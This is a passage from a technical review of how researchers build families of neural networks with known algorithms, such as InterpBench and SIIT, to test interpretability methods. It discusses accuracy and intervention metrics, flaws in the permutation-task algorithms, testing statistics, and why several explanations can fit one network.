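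Sun and Toneva argue that, in principle, some intervention should turn one implementation of an algorithm into any other. That is plausible if interventions can replace any component with any function, but name swaps in heads outside the circuit reach only a small part of those implementations. They acknowledge that the choice of interventions determines the level at which the procedure compares algorithms, and that there is surprisingly little research on how to make that choice. A researcher who alters only the heads outside the circuit in effect treats any change to the heads inside it as a change of algorithm.

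### Limiting how far training can move the weights

Training can also change the weights that implement the algorithm, but it risks replacing the algorithm with something else. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) start from weights that carry out a known algorithm and train with a penalty for moving away from them. Their goal is to make accurate image classifiers that people can understand, but the same approach could produce a family of networks for testing interpretability methods.

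Their algorithm is the scattering transform, which describes the texture of an image using wavelets, small filters that respond to stripes of a particular direction and spacing. The transform slides each wavelet over the image, records how strongly it responds at each place, applies further wavelets to the resulting maps and averages over large areas. A convolutional network, which is built from such sliding filters, can compute the transform exactly if its initial weights θ₀ are the wavelets. A linear classifier then assigns the image to a class.

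Training has two phases. In the first, the filters stay frozen and only the classifier learns. In the second, all the weights can change, and training minimises

classification loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖,

where θ stands for the current filter weights. Zhang and colleagues tried λ = 0, 0.1 and 1. This is a soft limit, because the filters can move any distance if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty, and with λ = 0 there is no penalty at all. They introduce the penalty with the distance squared but write it unsquared when describing the training runs. The difference matters for small changes. A squared penalty barely resists them, while an unsquared one pulls equally hard at any distance.

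They also give a statistical reason for the limit. Suppose the weights stay within a distance *R* of their starting values, and small changes to such weights have only small effects on the outputs. Then the gap between training and test error has an upper bound that grows roughly in proportion to *R*/√*M*, where *M* is the number of training images. Halving *R* therefore lowers the bound about as much as quadrupling *M*.

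The table shows test accuracy, in per cent, after training on all the available images. DTD and SuroTex contain textures, EuroSAT contains satellite images, and MinC-2500 contains photographs of materials. The "random start" network has the same architecture but doesn't begin from wavelets.

| Data set | Wavelets frozen | Wavelet start, λ = 1 | Wavelet start, λ = 0 | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
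| DTD | 35.42 | 40.80 | 43.25 | 34.10 |
| EuroSAT | 87.10 | 91.98 | 94.45 | 91.98 |
| MinC-2500 | 40.57 | 50.03 | 57.19 | 55.36 |
| SuroTex | 94.60 | 97.63 | 98.87 | 98.77 |

Starting from the algorithm helped most when data was scarce. With 0.5% of the EuroSAT training images, the network that started from wavelets reached 64.77% accuracy without a penalty, compared with 45.40% from a random start. Average accuracy was lower with the penalty (λ = 1) than without it (λ = 0) for all four data sets and every amount of training data. The stronger penalty usually narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. On the full MinC-2500 data, the gap shrank from 20.20 to 3.02 percentage points, mainly because training accuracy fell from about 77% to 53%.

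To find out whether the trained filters were still wavelets, Zhang and colleagues made three checks:

- A wavelet's weights must add up to zero, so that it ignores uniform brightness. The filters of the randomly started networks clearly failed this test. The typical filter in the networks that started from wavelets came much closer to passing. Their worst filters deteriorated as the training set grew, though the penalty limited the damage.
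- They measured the distance from each filter to the most similar wavelet of the original type. For networks that had moved equally far from their starting weights, the distance was much smaller after a wavelet start than after a random one.
- They compared the direction, frequency and width of each fitted wavelet with those of its counterpart in the original set. The changes were close to zero with λ = 1. With λ = 0 they were substantially larger on every data set except EuroSAT.

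These checks support the claim that the trained network roughly keeps its original interpretation, but they don't establish that it still carries out the scattering transform. Each filter initially works on one image channel at a time, but fine-tuning lets the network combine channels, so it could combine the filters' responses in a new way even if every filter remained a wavelet. Zhang and colleagues didn't use interchange interventions, which could reveal such a change.

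Distance between weights is also a poor measure of distance between algorithms. In the two-neuron network above, swapping the neurons moves the weights by √10 ≈ 3.2 without changing the computation. Raising the first output weight from 3 to 4 moves them by only 1 but changes the answer on (3, 1) from 16 to 20. A small enough limit on that distance keeps the outputs close to the original, but it also keeps the family's members close to one another. A looser limit allows more variety, but then each network has to be tested separately.

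## Checking that every network in the family is correct

A family of networks can only test an interpretability method if its label is right. The label can be wrong because the reference algorithm doesn't solve the task, because a network's outputs differ from the algorithm's, or because a network produces the right outputs by some other computation. Each problem needs its own check, because a network whose outputs match the algorithm's may still be following a faulty algorithm or computing those outputs in a different way.

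A researcher can check the algorithm without a network by comparing the program with an independent solution or working through it by hand. They can check the outputs by running the network on many inputs, and the computation by intervening on the network's parts.

### The measures

Let H be the reference algorithm, L the network and *y* the correct output for the base *b*. As before, L(*b*; *P* ← *s*) is the network's output on *b* when part *P* takes the value it would have on the source *s*. Π(*V*) is the part aligned with the variable *V*, and *U* is an unaligned part. Four of the measures are shares of the cases tested:

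accuracy = share of inputs with L(*b*) = *y*

IIA = share of interventions with L(*b*; Π(*V*) ← *s*) = H(*b*; *V* ← *s*)

SIIA = share of interventions with L(*b*; *U* ← *s*) = L(*b*)

node effect of *P* = share of interventions with L(*b*; *P* ← *s*) ≠ *y*

For numerical outputs, Gupta and colleagues count a difference of 0.05 or more as a change.

An unaligned part should have a node effect of 0, and an aligned part should have the same node effect as its counterpart in the compiled network. That effect can be well below 1, because swapping a variable between two inputs changes nothing if it has the same values on both. For example, the variable is_x has the values 1, 0 on both "x a" and "x c".

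If a network makes no mistakes, its SIIA is 1 minus the average node effect of its unaligned parts. This doesn't hold for a network that makes mistakes, because node effect compares the output with the correct answer, while SIIA compares it with the network's own answer before the intervention.

These measures ignore any change too small to alter the answer. For categorical tasks, Gupta and colleagues therefore add a normalised version of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct answer:

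[KL(L(*b*; *P* ← *s*), *y*) − KL(L(*b*), *y*)] / [KL(L(*s*), *y*) − KL(L(*b*), *y*)]

The result is 0 if the intervention has no effect and 1 if it does as much damage as replacing the whole input. Suppose the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on the base, 0.6 after the intervention and 0.1 on the source. If the divergence is the negative logarithm of that probability, the three values are 0.11, 0.51 and 2.30, and the normalised divergence is 0.18. The node effect for this pair is 0 because the correct answer is still the most likely one after the intervention. The normalised divergence is unreliable when the base and source have the same correct answer, because the denominator is then close to zero.

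### What Gupta and colleagues found in InterpBench

InterpBench's main networks score 100% on both IIA and SIIA, but Gupta and colleagues used the same validation data to decide when to stop training, so these scores are not an independent test. They also measured the node effect of every part on a test set, both for these networks and for networks trained the same way except with plain IIT.

On seven randomly chosen tasks, unaligned parts consistently had large effects in the IIT networks and small effects in the SIIT networks, which were trained with the strictness penalty. On five categorical tasks, the normalised divergence also separated aligned from unaligned parts in most SIIT networks but not in most IIT networks. Gupta and colleagues did not expect the SIIT networks' divergences to match those of the compiled networks exactly, because Tracr sets weights to produce the right answer,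 not to maximise its probability.

In 12 of the 16 main SIIT networks, the node effect of every unaligned part rounds to 0.00. The largest exception is frac_prevs, where one unaligned part changed the output in 9% of interventions, which is hard to reconcile with an SIIA of 100%. An early version of the validation code tested only one part per batch of data, at least for IIA, so the validation may have missed the problem.

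The gap between the effects of aligned and unaligned parts also varies across networks. In the network that extracts unique tokens, the weakest aligned part had an effect of 0.13 and the strongest unaligned part had an effect of 0.04. In the network that copies its input unchanged, at least one aligned part had no effect, so interchange interventions could not reveal that it belongs to the circuit, even though it is in the answer key.

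A circuit worked out by hand did much worse on the same test. Gupta and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 small with 10,000 samples of the indirect object task. The average effect was 0.028 for parts in the published circuit and 0.009 for parts outside it, and some parts outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. These averages leave out the MLP in layer 0, which changed the output in 99.9% of interventions. The published circuit doesn't include this MLP because the researchers who found the circuit did not study it.

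Many of the 69 networks that Gupta and colleagues added later score slightly below 100%. For example, the network that counts how often each token occurs has an IIA of 99.919% and an SIIA of 99.623%. The training settings for another, listed in Hugging Face's *Add new models*, include early stopping at an accuracy threshold of 99.9%. Such small error rates matter little for most comparisons of methods, but they make the label approximate.

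### Replacing parts with an average or with zero

SIIT trains networks on interchange interventions, so a network might pass a test that uses them and fail others. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replaced each part's output with its average over the data set (mean ablation) or with zero (zero ablation). In a separate test, they ablated all the unaligned parts at once and measured the remaining accuracy. The table gives the results for seven of the main tasks.

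| Task | Largest effect of one unaligned part: value from another input | Average | Zero | Accuracy with all unaligned parts at average | At zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" so far (frac_prevs) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0% | 13.1% |
| Share of opening minus closing brackets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Copy the input | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 82.9% | 52.7% |
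| Extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 88.9% | 54.4% |
| Detect spam keywords | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Classify tokens by emoji | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |

When single parts are ablated, mean ablation confirms the interchange results but zero ablation does not. In the bracket network, zeroing one unaligned part changed the output every time. The constant contributions that SIIT allows would explain this, because mean ablation preserves them and zero ablation removes them. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the unaligned parts with large effects under zero ablation had small activations that varied little, though they could not explain all of them. They acknowledge that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

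Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing all the unaligned parts with their averages at once changes the output because it pushes the activations outside their normal range. But if every unaligned part were constant, each average would equal the part's usual value, and the replacement would change nothing (assuming a separate average for each position). At least some of the parts must therefore vary in ways that jointly affect the output, even though each alone has almost no effect.

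Gupta and colleagues also note that numerical tasks are sensitive to the strict tolerance of 0.05. For frac_prevs, accuracy when all unaligned parts are set to their average is 0% at that tolerance, 28.9% at 0.1, 84.1% at 0.25 and 98.9% at 0.5. The correct answers lie between 0 and 1, so even an error of 0.25 is large, and a network that always output 0.5 would score 100% at a tolerance of 0.5.

### What tests of one part at a time can miss

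Copying the input is the clearest example in the table. Setting any one unaligned part to zero had no measurable effect, but setting all of them to zero made the network wrong more than a third of the time. Several small contributions may have added up, or some parts may have served as backups for others, and testing one part at a time can't detect either case.

Replacing all the unaligned parts together can miss effects that cancel each other out, so a more thorough test replaces random subsets, as the later version of SIIT does in training. The example frac_prevs network, with two layers of four heads each, has eight unaligned parts and 255 non-empty subsets, few enough to test them all. A network with six layers of eight heads has 54 heads and MLPs in total, far too many to test every subset. If each unaligned part has a 50% chance of being in the subset, a fault that appears only when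 three particular parts change together will show up in one draw out of eight on average.

Standard IIA has the same gap for aligned parts because it replaces one variable at a time. A network can match the algorithm whenever one variable is replaced but differ from it when several are replaced together, and causal abstraction requires a match in both cases.

### The six permutation algorithms

In Sun and Toneva's permutation task, a network should answer "yes" if a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva devised the six reference algorithms by hand, implemented them by combining RASP programs from InterpBench, and compiled the results with Tracr. They then trained the 600 networks with SIIT. The steps below follow their appendix.

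| Algorithm | Steps | Does it solve the task? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort; take the difference between each number and the next; check whether all the differences are equal | Wrong for ten identical numbers |
| 2 | Sort from high to low; add its index to each number; check whether all the results are equal | Yes |
| 3 | Sort; interleave the list with its reverse; add each number to the one next to it; check whether all the sums are equal | No |
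| 4 | Sort; check whether even and odd numbers alternate | Yes |
| 5 | Check whether at least two numbers are equal; add each number to the next; check whether all the sums are equal | Depends on how the steps combine |
| 6 | Replace each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list; check whether at least two counts are equal | Yes, with "yes" and "no" swapped |

Algorithm 1 accepts every permutation, because all the differences in 1, 2, …, 10 are 1. But it also accepts lists such as 7, 7, …, 7, where all the differences are 0. These ten lists, one for each number, are the only errors, because a common difference of 2 or more would take the list beyond 10.

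Algorithm 2 doesn't have this problem. Adding the indices 0 to 9 to the list 10, 9, …, 1 gives 10 in every position, but adding them to ten 7s gives 7, 8, …, 16. Algorithm 4 is also correct. Equal neighbours are both even or both odd, so a sorted list that alternates between even and odd has no repeats. Ten different whole numbers from 1 to 10 must be a permutation of 1 to 10.

Algorithm 3 interleaves a list with its reverse, so 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 1, 4, 2, 3, 3, 2, 4, 1. If "next to it" means adding separate pairs, the sums are all 5 and the algorithm accepts the permutation. But it then also accepts any list that is symmetric about its middle, such as five 1s and five 10s, where every pair adds up to 11. There are 93,752,950 such lists of ten numbers, of which only 3,628,800 are permutations.

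Under the other reading, the algorithm adds every number to the next one. For four numbers, the sums are 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, so the algorithm rejects the permutation. With ten numbers, it rejects every permutation and accepts only the ten lists of identical numbers. A transformer might keep only the first ten numbers of the interleaved list, since the input has ten positions, but neither reading works even then.

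In Algorithm 5, checking for repeats is enough to solve the task, because ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no repeats must include each number once. It is unclear what the remaining steps add:

- If they use the original list, no permutation can pass them. Equal sums require the first and third numbers to be the same.
- If they use the result of the check, and that result is the same "yes" or "no" at every position, all the sums are equal and the algorithm accepts every list.
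- If the check marks each repeated number separately, the algorithm accepts permutations but also 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, in which every number has a mark.

Algorithm 6 gives two numbers the same count if and only if they are equal. If two counts are equal, then the list is not a permutation, and the answer has to be reversed.

These faults are in brief descriptions, and the programs may not share them. Sun and Toneva have released their code, which determines what the networks learned to follow. The programs may, for example, exclude identical numbers in Algorithm 1 or combine the steps of Algorithm 5 sensibly. The sorting program also matters, because Tracr's version for distinct numbers would send two equal numbers to the same position, and lists with equal numbers are the ones the task requires a network to reject. The appendix also describes learning the programs from data with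 Friedman and colleagues' method, although the main text presents all six algorithms as written by hand.

Checking the programs would take little compute. The four algorithms that start by sorting ignore the original order, so they only need to be tested once on each of the 92,378 possible sorted lists.

### What 96% accuracy shows

Sun and Toneva report that all 600 networks are more than 96% accurate. They don't report how they drew the test inputs, which makes the figure hard to interpret. There are 10¹⁰ possible lists and 10! = 3,628,800 permutations, so 0.036% of lists are permutations. On lists drawn uniformly at random, a network that always answers "no" would be 99.96% accurate.

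A test with equal numbers of permutations and other lists would be more informative, but a network that scores 96% on it could still be using a shortcut. The numbers in a permutation always add up to 55, so a network could compute the list's average with a single attention head and answer "yes" if it is 5.5. The table compares this rule with others on both kinds of test.

| Rule | Random lists | Half permutations, half random other lists |
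|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 99.96% | 50% |
| Answer "yes" if the sum is 55 | 95.71% | 97.86% |
| Algorithm 3 with separate pairs | 99.10% | 99.55% |
| Algorithm 3 with every successor | 99.96% | 50% |
| Algorithm 1 | Above 99.99% | Above 99.99% |

The sum rule does well on the balanced test because typical random lists are easy to reject. On average they contain only six or seven different numbers. Lists with exactly one repeated and one missing number are harder, but they make up just 1.6% of all lists. A test set should include many of these, as well as many non-permutations that add up to 55.

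The meaning of an accuracy score also depends on which answers count as correct. Gupta and colleagues use the compiled network's answers. If Sun and Toneva did the same, their accuracy measures agreement with each program, and a network that exactly implemented a faulty program would score 100%. If they used the true answers and a balanced test, an accuracy above 96% would at least rule out the second version of Algorithm 3.

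### What is missing for the networks' inner parts

Sun and Toneva report neither IIA nor SIIA for the 600 networks. The networks probably follow their algorithms to some degree, since SIIT penalises departures from them. But accuracy alone can't show how closely they do so, because a network that used the sum rule wherever it gives the same output as the intended algorithm would be just as accurate. Sun and Toneva's definition of an implementation allows some error in the output, but they don't give the tolerance for these networks.

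IIA would also need carefully chosen inputs. If an intervention replaces the whole sorted list, the correct output is the right answer for the source, which is "no" for 99.96% of random lists. A network that always answers "no" would have an IIA of 99.96% for this variable, and an SIIA of 100% because its output never changes. Reporting how often the interventions should change the output would expose such a network.

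Even a perfect IIA on balanced inputs would leave some doubt about which algorithm a network runs. In each of the four sorting algorithms, as the appendix describes them, every step uses only the result of the previous step. So replacing the full result of any step with its value on the source input gives the source's answer, whichever algorithm is running. To distinguish the algorithms, one has to intervene on a smaller variable, such as the sorted number at a single position. For example, changing the 2 to a 4 in the sorted list 1, 2, …, 10 leaves even and odd numbers alternating, so Algorithm 4 should still answer "yes", while Algorithm 1 should answer "no".

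If depth differs between the families, a method could also tell them apart without detecting anything about the algorithms. Sun and Toneva give each new network at least as many layers as the compiled one. If Tracr compiles Algorithm 1 step by step, the compiled network needs four attention layers in a row: to count the smaller numbers, move each number to its sorted position, fetch the next number and compare the differences. Every implementation of Algorithm 1 would then have at least four layers. Algorithm 6 has fewer steps and could fit in a shallower network. Sun and Toneva report a range of two to six layers across all 600 networks but don't break it down by algorithm.

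### How many tests are enough

A finite number of successful tests can only put an upper limit on the error rate. If a network fails on a share *p* of inputs, it passes *N* independent random tests with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest error rate that is compatible with *N* passes at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 0.3% after 1,000 tests without an error, and 0.03% after 10,000. The validation sets for InterpBench's main networks contained between 4,000 and 24,000 inputs. That many independent interventions without an error would normally put the limit between 0.0125% and 0.075%, but those figures don't hold here because the researchers also used the data to decide when to stop training.

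The limit applies to one network. For 95% confidence that all 600 networks in a collection are below the limit, the 3 becomes about 9.4, because the chance that at least one faulty network passes by luck grows with the number of networks.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. On average, 10,000 random lists of ten numbers include fewer than four permutations, so a network could fail on most permutations and still pass every test. Rare errors are also hard to find by chance. Algorithm 1 fails on ten lists out of 10¹⁰, so a researcher would need about 3 billion random lists for a 95% chance of finding one.

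Exhaustive testing avoids these problems when the number of inputs is small enough. At a million lists per second, testing one network on all 10¹⁰ lists would take just under three hours, and testing 600 networks would take about 70 days on one machine. Training them would take a comparable amount of time if each network took between one and eight hours, as in InterpBench. Testing a network on all the permutations would take four seconds, and testing it on every list with exactly one repeated and one missing number would take less than three minutes.

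There are far more interventions than inputs. Ten-number lists form 10²⁰ pairs of base and source, and testing them all would take about three million years at the same speed. With lists of five numbers from 1 to 5, there are only 3,125 inputs and 9,765,625 pairs, so a researcher could test every intervention on a single part. Permutations would also make up 3.8% of all lists instead of 0.036%.

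## Why one network can fit several algorithms

A network that passes the checks for outputs and interventions fits its reference algorithm, but it may fit other algorithms too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether only one explanation of a network can meet the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They call this property identifiability, a term from statistics for when only one set of parameter values is compatible with the data. In the small networks they studied, more than one explanation almost always met the standards.

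### A network with two correct readings

Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The blog post *Paper Spotlight* (2025) explains their argument with an XOR network small enough to check by hand. It has three hidden neurons. The first, *h*₁, copies the first input, *h*₂ copies the second, and *h*₃ is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output is 1 if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃ is greater than 1/2. (The activations are only very close to 0 and 1, but rounding them changes nothing here.)

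One reading is that the network computes "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", and outputs 1 if either is true. The other is that it computes "not both" and "at least one", and outputs 1 if both are true.

| Inputs | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ | Only first: *h*₁ − *h*₃ | Only second: *h*₂ − *h*₃ | Not both: 1 − *h*₃ | At least one: *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
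| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two variables sum to *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃, so the output is 1 if their sum exceeds 1/2, which makes it the OR of the two. The other two sum to *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃ + 1, so the output is 1 if their sum exceeds 3/2, which makes it their AND.

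Interchange interventions can't settle which reading is right, because each reading correctly predicts the effect of changing its own variables. For example, if the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 0), giving "not both" its source value changes it from 0 to 1 while "at least one" stays at 1, so the second reading predicts an output of 1. In the network, the sum rises from 1 to 2 and the output does become 1. The predicted and actual outputs match for every base, source and variable in both readings, because the output depends only on the sum.

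### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux and colleagues trained their networks instead of setting the weights by hand. The XOR network in their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons. They searched it exhaustively in two ways that correspond to the two usual strategies in interpretability research.

The search that starts from circuits has two steps:

1. List every possible circuit, remove the rest of the network, and keep the circuit if it still computes XOR perfectly.
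2. Go through each remaining circuit layer by layer and list the logic gates that each neuron could represent, given the gates already assigned to the neurons that feed it. A gate qualifies if some cut-off separates the activations that should mean 1 from those that should mean 0.

They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

The search that starts from algorithms takes a formula for XOR, tries every way of assigning its intermediate results to groups of neurons, and keeps the assignments with perfect IIA. The researchers tried only two formulas. Both fit the network, with 159 assignments in total, excluding any made redundant by a simpler one.

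The 45,543 readings passed a weaker test than the 159 assignments. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network, and some differ only for combinations of neuron values that no input produces. In two of these readings, the last hidden layer has a neuron *p* that is 0 only when exactly one input is 1, and a neuron *q* that is 0 only when both inputs are 1. In one reading the output is "not *p*", and in the other it is "*q* and not *p*". These agree on every input because *p* and *q* are never both 0. But with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing *q*'s base value with its source value makes both neurons 0. The output should then be 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second, so at least one of them must fail.

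Some of the algorithms that passed the stronger test are also closely related. Of the 56 formulas for XOR that the researchers listed, four fitted this second network, with 12 assignments in total. All four are built from "both inputs are 1" and "at least one input is 1", or the negations of these. Two use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 1. An alignment already includes a translation of values, so these two are arguably one algorithm.

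The counts still show a real problem, which grew with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on networks with two hidden layers of two to five neurons, trained on various logic gates:

| | Two neurons per layer (median) | Five neurons per layer (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings found from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Assignments found from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

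These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. The figures for circuits are lower limits, because the researchers tested only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. In networks with three neurons per layer, the number fell as the tasks increased from one logic gate to four, but did not change significantly from four to six. The researchers had expected that training on more tasks would make a network use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer spare neurons for alternative explanations. This result is a reason to prefer families of networks that are not much larger than their algorithm needs, although such networks are also less like ordinary ones.

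Other changes to the training didn't solve the problem. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. The average number of algorithms barely changed, from 2.70 to 2.56. This number matters more than the number of readings for deciding which algorithm a network runs, and it is much less alarming.

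The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. They didn't test which algorithms fitted, so this example concerns only where the computation happens. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

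### Alignments that do the work themselves

The variables in both readings of the XOR network are simple sums and differences of activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study alignments with no limit on their complexity. Each alignment uses a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. To intervene, they convert the base and source activations, replace the base's coordinates for a variable with the source's, convert the result back and run the rest of the network.

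They prove that, if this function can be anything reversible, every algorithm for a task fits every network under interchange interventions, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible answer;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own and leave at least one spare in each layer;
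- the network solves the task.

The second condition means that a layer's activations identify the input, so the function can compute any variable of the algorithm from them and store it in one coordinate. A swap may create a combination of coordinates that no input produces, but the function can convert each such combination back into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The third condition ensures that such activations exist. Because the alignment itself then carries out the algorithm, a perfect IIA is no evidence of how the network computes its answers.

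A network that adds three numbers by keeping only *a* and *b* + *c* fails the second condition. It can't be made to fit (*a* + *b*) + *c*, however complicated the alignment, because it no longer has the separate values of *b* and *c*. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the condition, and they cite evidence that it roughly holds in practice.

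The proof shows only that a suitable function exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such functions from data. In one task, a network had to label two pairs of vectors as alike if both pairs matched or neither did. In a trained three-layer network, rotations of the activations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find early on. But with a flexible non-linear function, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex functions even reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights. The method failed for one algorithm, which first copies the first vector. Its IIA stayed around 50%, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of the functions they trained.

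The second task was indirect object identification, the name-completion task, in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names occur. With a non-linear function, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. After full training, the fit was worse in the two smallest models, which never learn the task. The largest model starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but its IIA with the most complex function was nearly perfect from the start of training.

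Networks that can't do the task don't meet the theorem's last condition, so the theorem doesn't cover these results. They are strong evidence that a high IIA from a flexible alignment is not enough to show that a network runs an algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues discuss several ways to make the test meaningful again. The most common restriction is to allow only linear alignments. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of these alignments roughly followed the model's accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end. But IIA was sometimes higher than accuracy, so even a linear alignment may learn part of the task. Researchers could also report how IIA depends on the alignment's complexity, or borrow methods from work on probes, where the same dispute arose earlier and was never settled.

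Another safeguard is to test an alignment on values absent from its training data. The non-linear alignment had a low IIA on test sentences when their names differed from those in the training sentences, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. This check is easy to add to any evaluation, but it can't distinguish between two readings that both generalise, such as those of the XOR network.

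### Two algorithms side by side

Sun and Toneva make a related argument that "same algorithm" needs a fixed level of detail. Requiring only that some description fit both networks is too weak, because a single-step description fits any two networks with the same behaviour. An alternative is to look for a more detailed network that fits the descriptions of both networks, but Sun and Toneva prove that this also makes all networks with the same behaviour equivalent. They prove this by constructing a network that runs both computations in parallel and averages the two outputs.

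A network that adds three numbers could have two branches, one holding *a* + *b* and *c*, the other holding *a* and *b* + *c*. Its output is half the sum of these four values. For the input (1, 3, 5), the values are 4, 5, 1 and 8, so the output is 18/2 = 9. Both (*a* + *b*) + *c* and *a* + (*b* + *c*) correctly describe part of this network.

Whether both algorithms also pass the usual test depends on which alignments are allowed. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the two algorithms should output 14 and 12, as before. The table shows the network's output when the intervention changes only the value in question and when it also adjusts the other branch.

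| Value replaced | Algorithm's output | Network, only that value changed | Network, other branch adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b*, from 4 to 9 | 14 | 11.5 | 14 |
| *b* + *c*, from 8 to 11 | 12 | 10.5 | 12 |

If the alignment links each variable to a single neuron, both algorithms fail because the other branch still contributes its old answer. Sun and Toneva's proof avoids this by comparing each algorithm with the output of its own branch, not with the average. The last column uses a linear alignment that treats a change in *a* + *b* as a change in *b* alone. Raising *a* + *b* by 5 therefore also raises *b* + *c* by 5, and the output is (9 + 5 + 1 + 13)/2 = 14. A similar alignment works for the second algorithm, so both pass at the final output.

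Fixing the list of variables is therefore not enough without a limit on alignments. Sun and Toneva give another reason for this limit. If two networks behave identically and each has a variable that doesn't affect the output, an unrestricted translation can turn either into the other. A single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers, so the unused variable can store whatever the translation would otherwise lose.

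### Ways to narrow the choice

Stricter alignments can rule out some readings. Suppose each variable in the XOR network must correspond to one or more whole neurons. The second reading still passes every intervention, because "not both" can be *h*₃ and "at least one" can be *h*₁ and *h*₂ together. The first reading fails because, with three neurons and two variables, at least one variable has only one neuron, and no single neuron responds correctly for either of that reading's variables. For example, if *h*₁ stands for "only the first input is 1", copying its value on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) turns the output on, although the variable is 0 on both inputs.

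This restriction favours one reading for a reason that has little to do with XOR. It would also reject correct descriptions of networks that spread a variable over many neurons or have a rotated residual stream. Linear alignments avoid this problem, but they accept both readings of the XOR network, even when the directions for different variables must be at right angles.

Strictness addresses a different weakness. Méloux and colleagues point out that IIA alone doesn't justify leaving part of a network out of a description, whereas the theory of causal abstraction requires a causal reason. With one neuron per variable, a strict test would reject a description of only one branch of the side-by-side adder, because it leaves out neurons that change the output. But a strict test can't distinguish between the two readings of the XOR network, because in both, anything in the hidden layer that the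 variables leave out has no effect on the output.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably help either. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, sparsity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one.

One can also accept several explanations as valid. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motion with different quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this approach reasonable if the purpose of an explanation is to predict or control a network. Both readings of the XOR network would serve that purpose. Accepting both is less satisfactory if the aim is to find out which algorithm the network really runs, and in that case they suggest combining several kinds of evidence.

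Sun and Toneva address this by comparing whole families of networks. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, under a stated class of alignments. The side-by-side adder belongs to both families when linear alignments are allowed. But a network that keeps only *a* + *b* and *c* belongs to one family, and a network that keeps only *a* and *b* + *c* belongs to the other, so the two algorithms are different even though their families overlap.

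This is probably the best of these answers for generated families, because it allows a network to have more than one reading. It still depends on the class of alignments, since a wider class adds networks to both families and can erase the difference between them. The method compares algorithms, so it doesn't determine which one is run by a particular network that belongs to both families.

### What the label on a generated network means

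The label on a generated network names the algorithm that researchers trained it to follow, under the alignment they chose. In InterpBench, that alignment links steps of the program to whole attention heads and MLPs. Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't undermine such a label, because the researchers fix the alignment before training and swap the full output of each part. Applying a reversible function to that output before the swap and undoing it afterward would give the same result as the swap alone, so the function can't perform any of the algorithm's computation.

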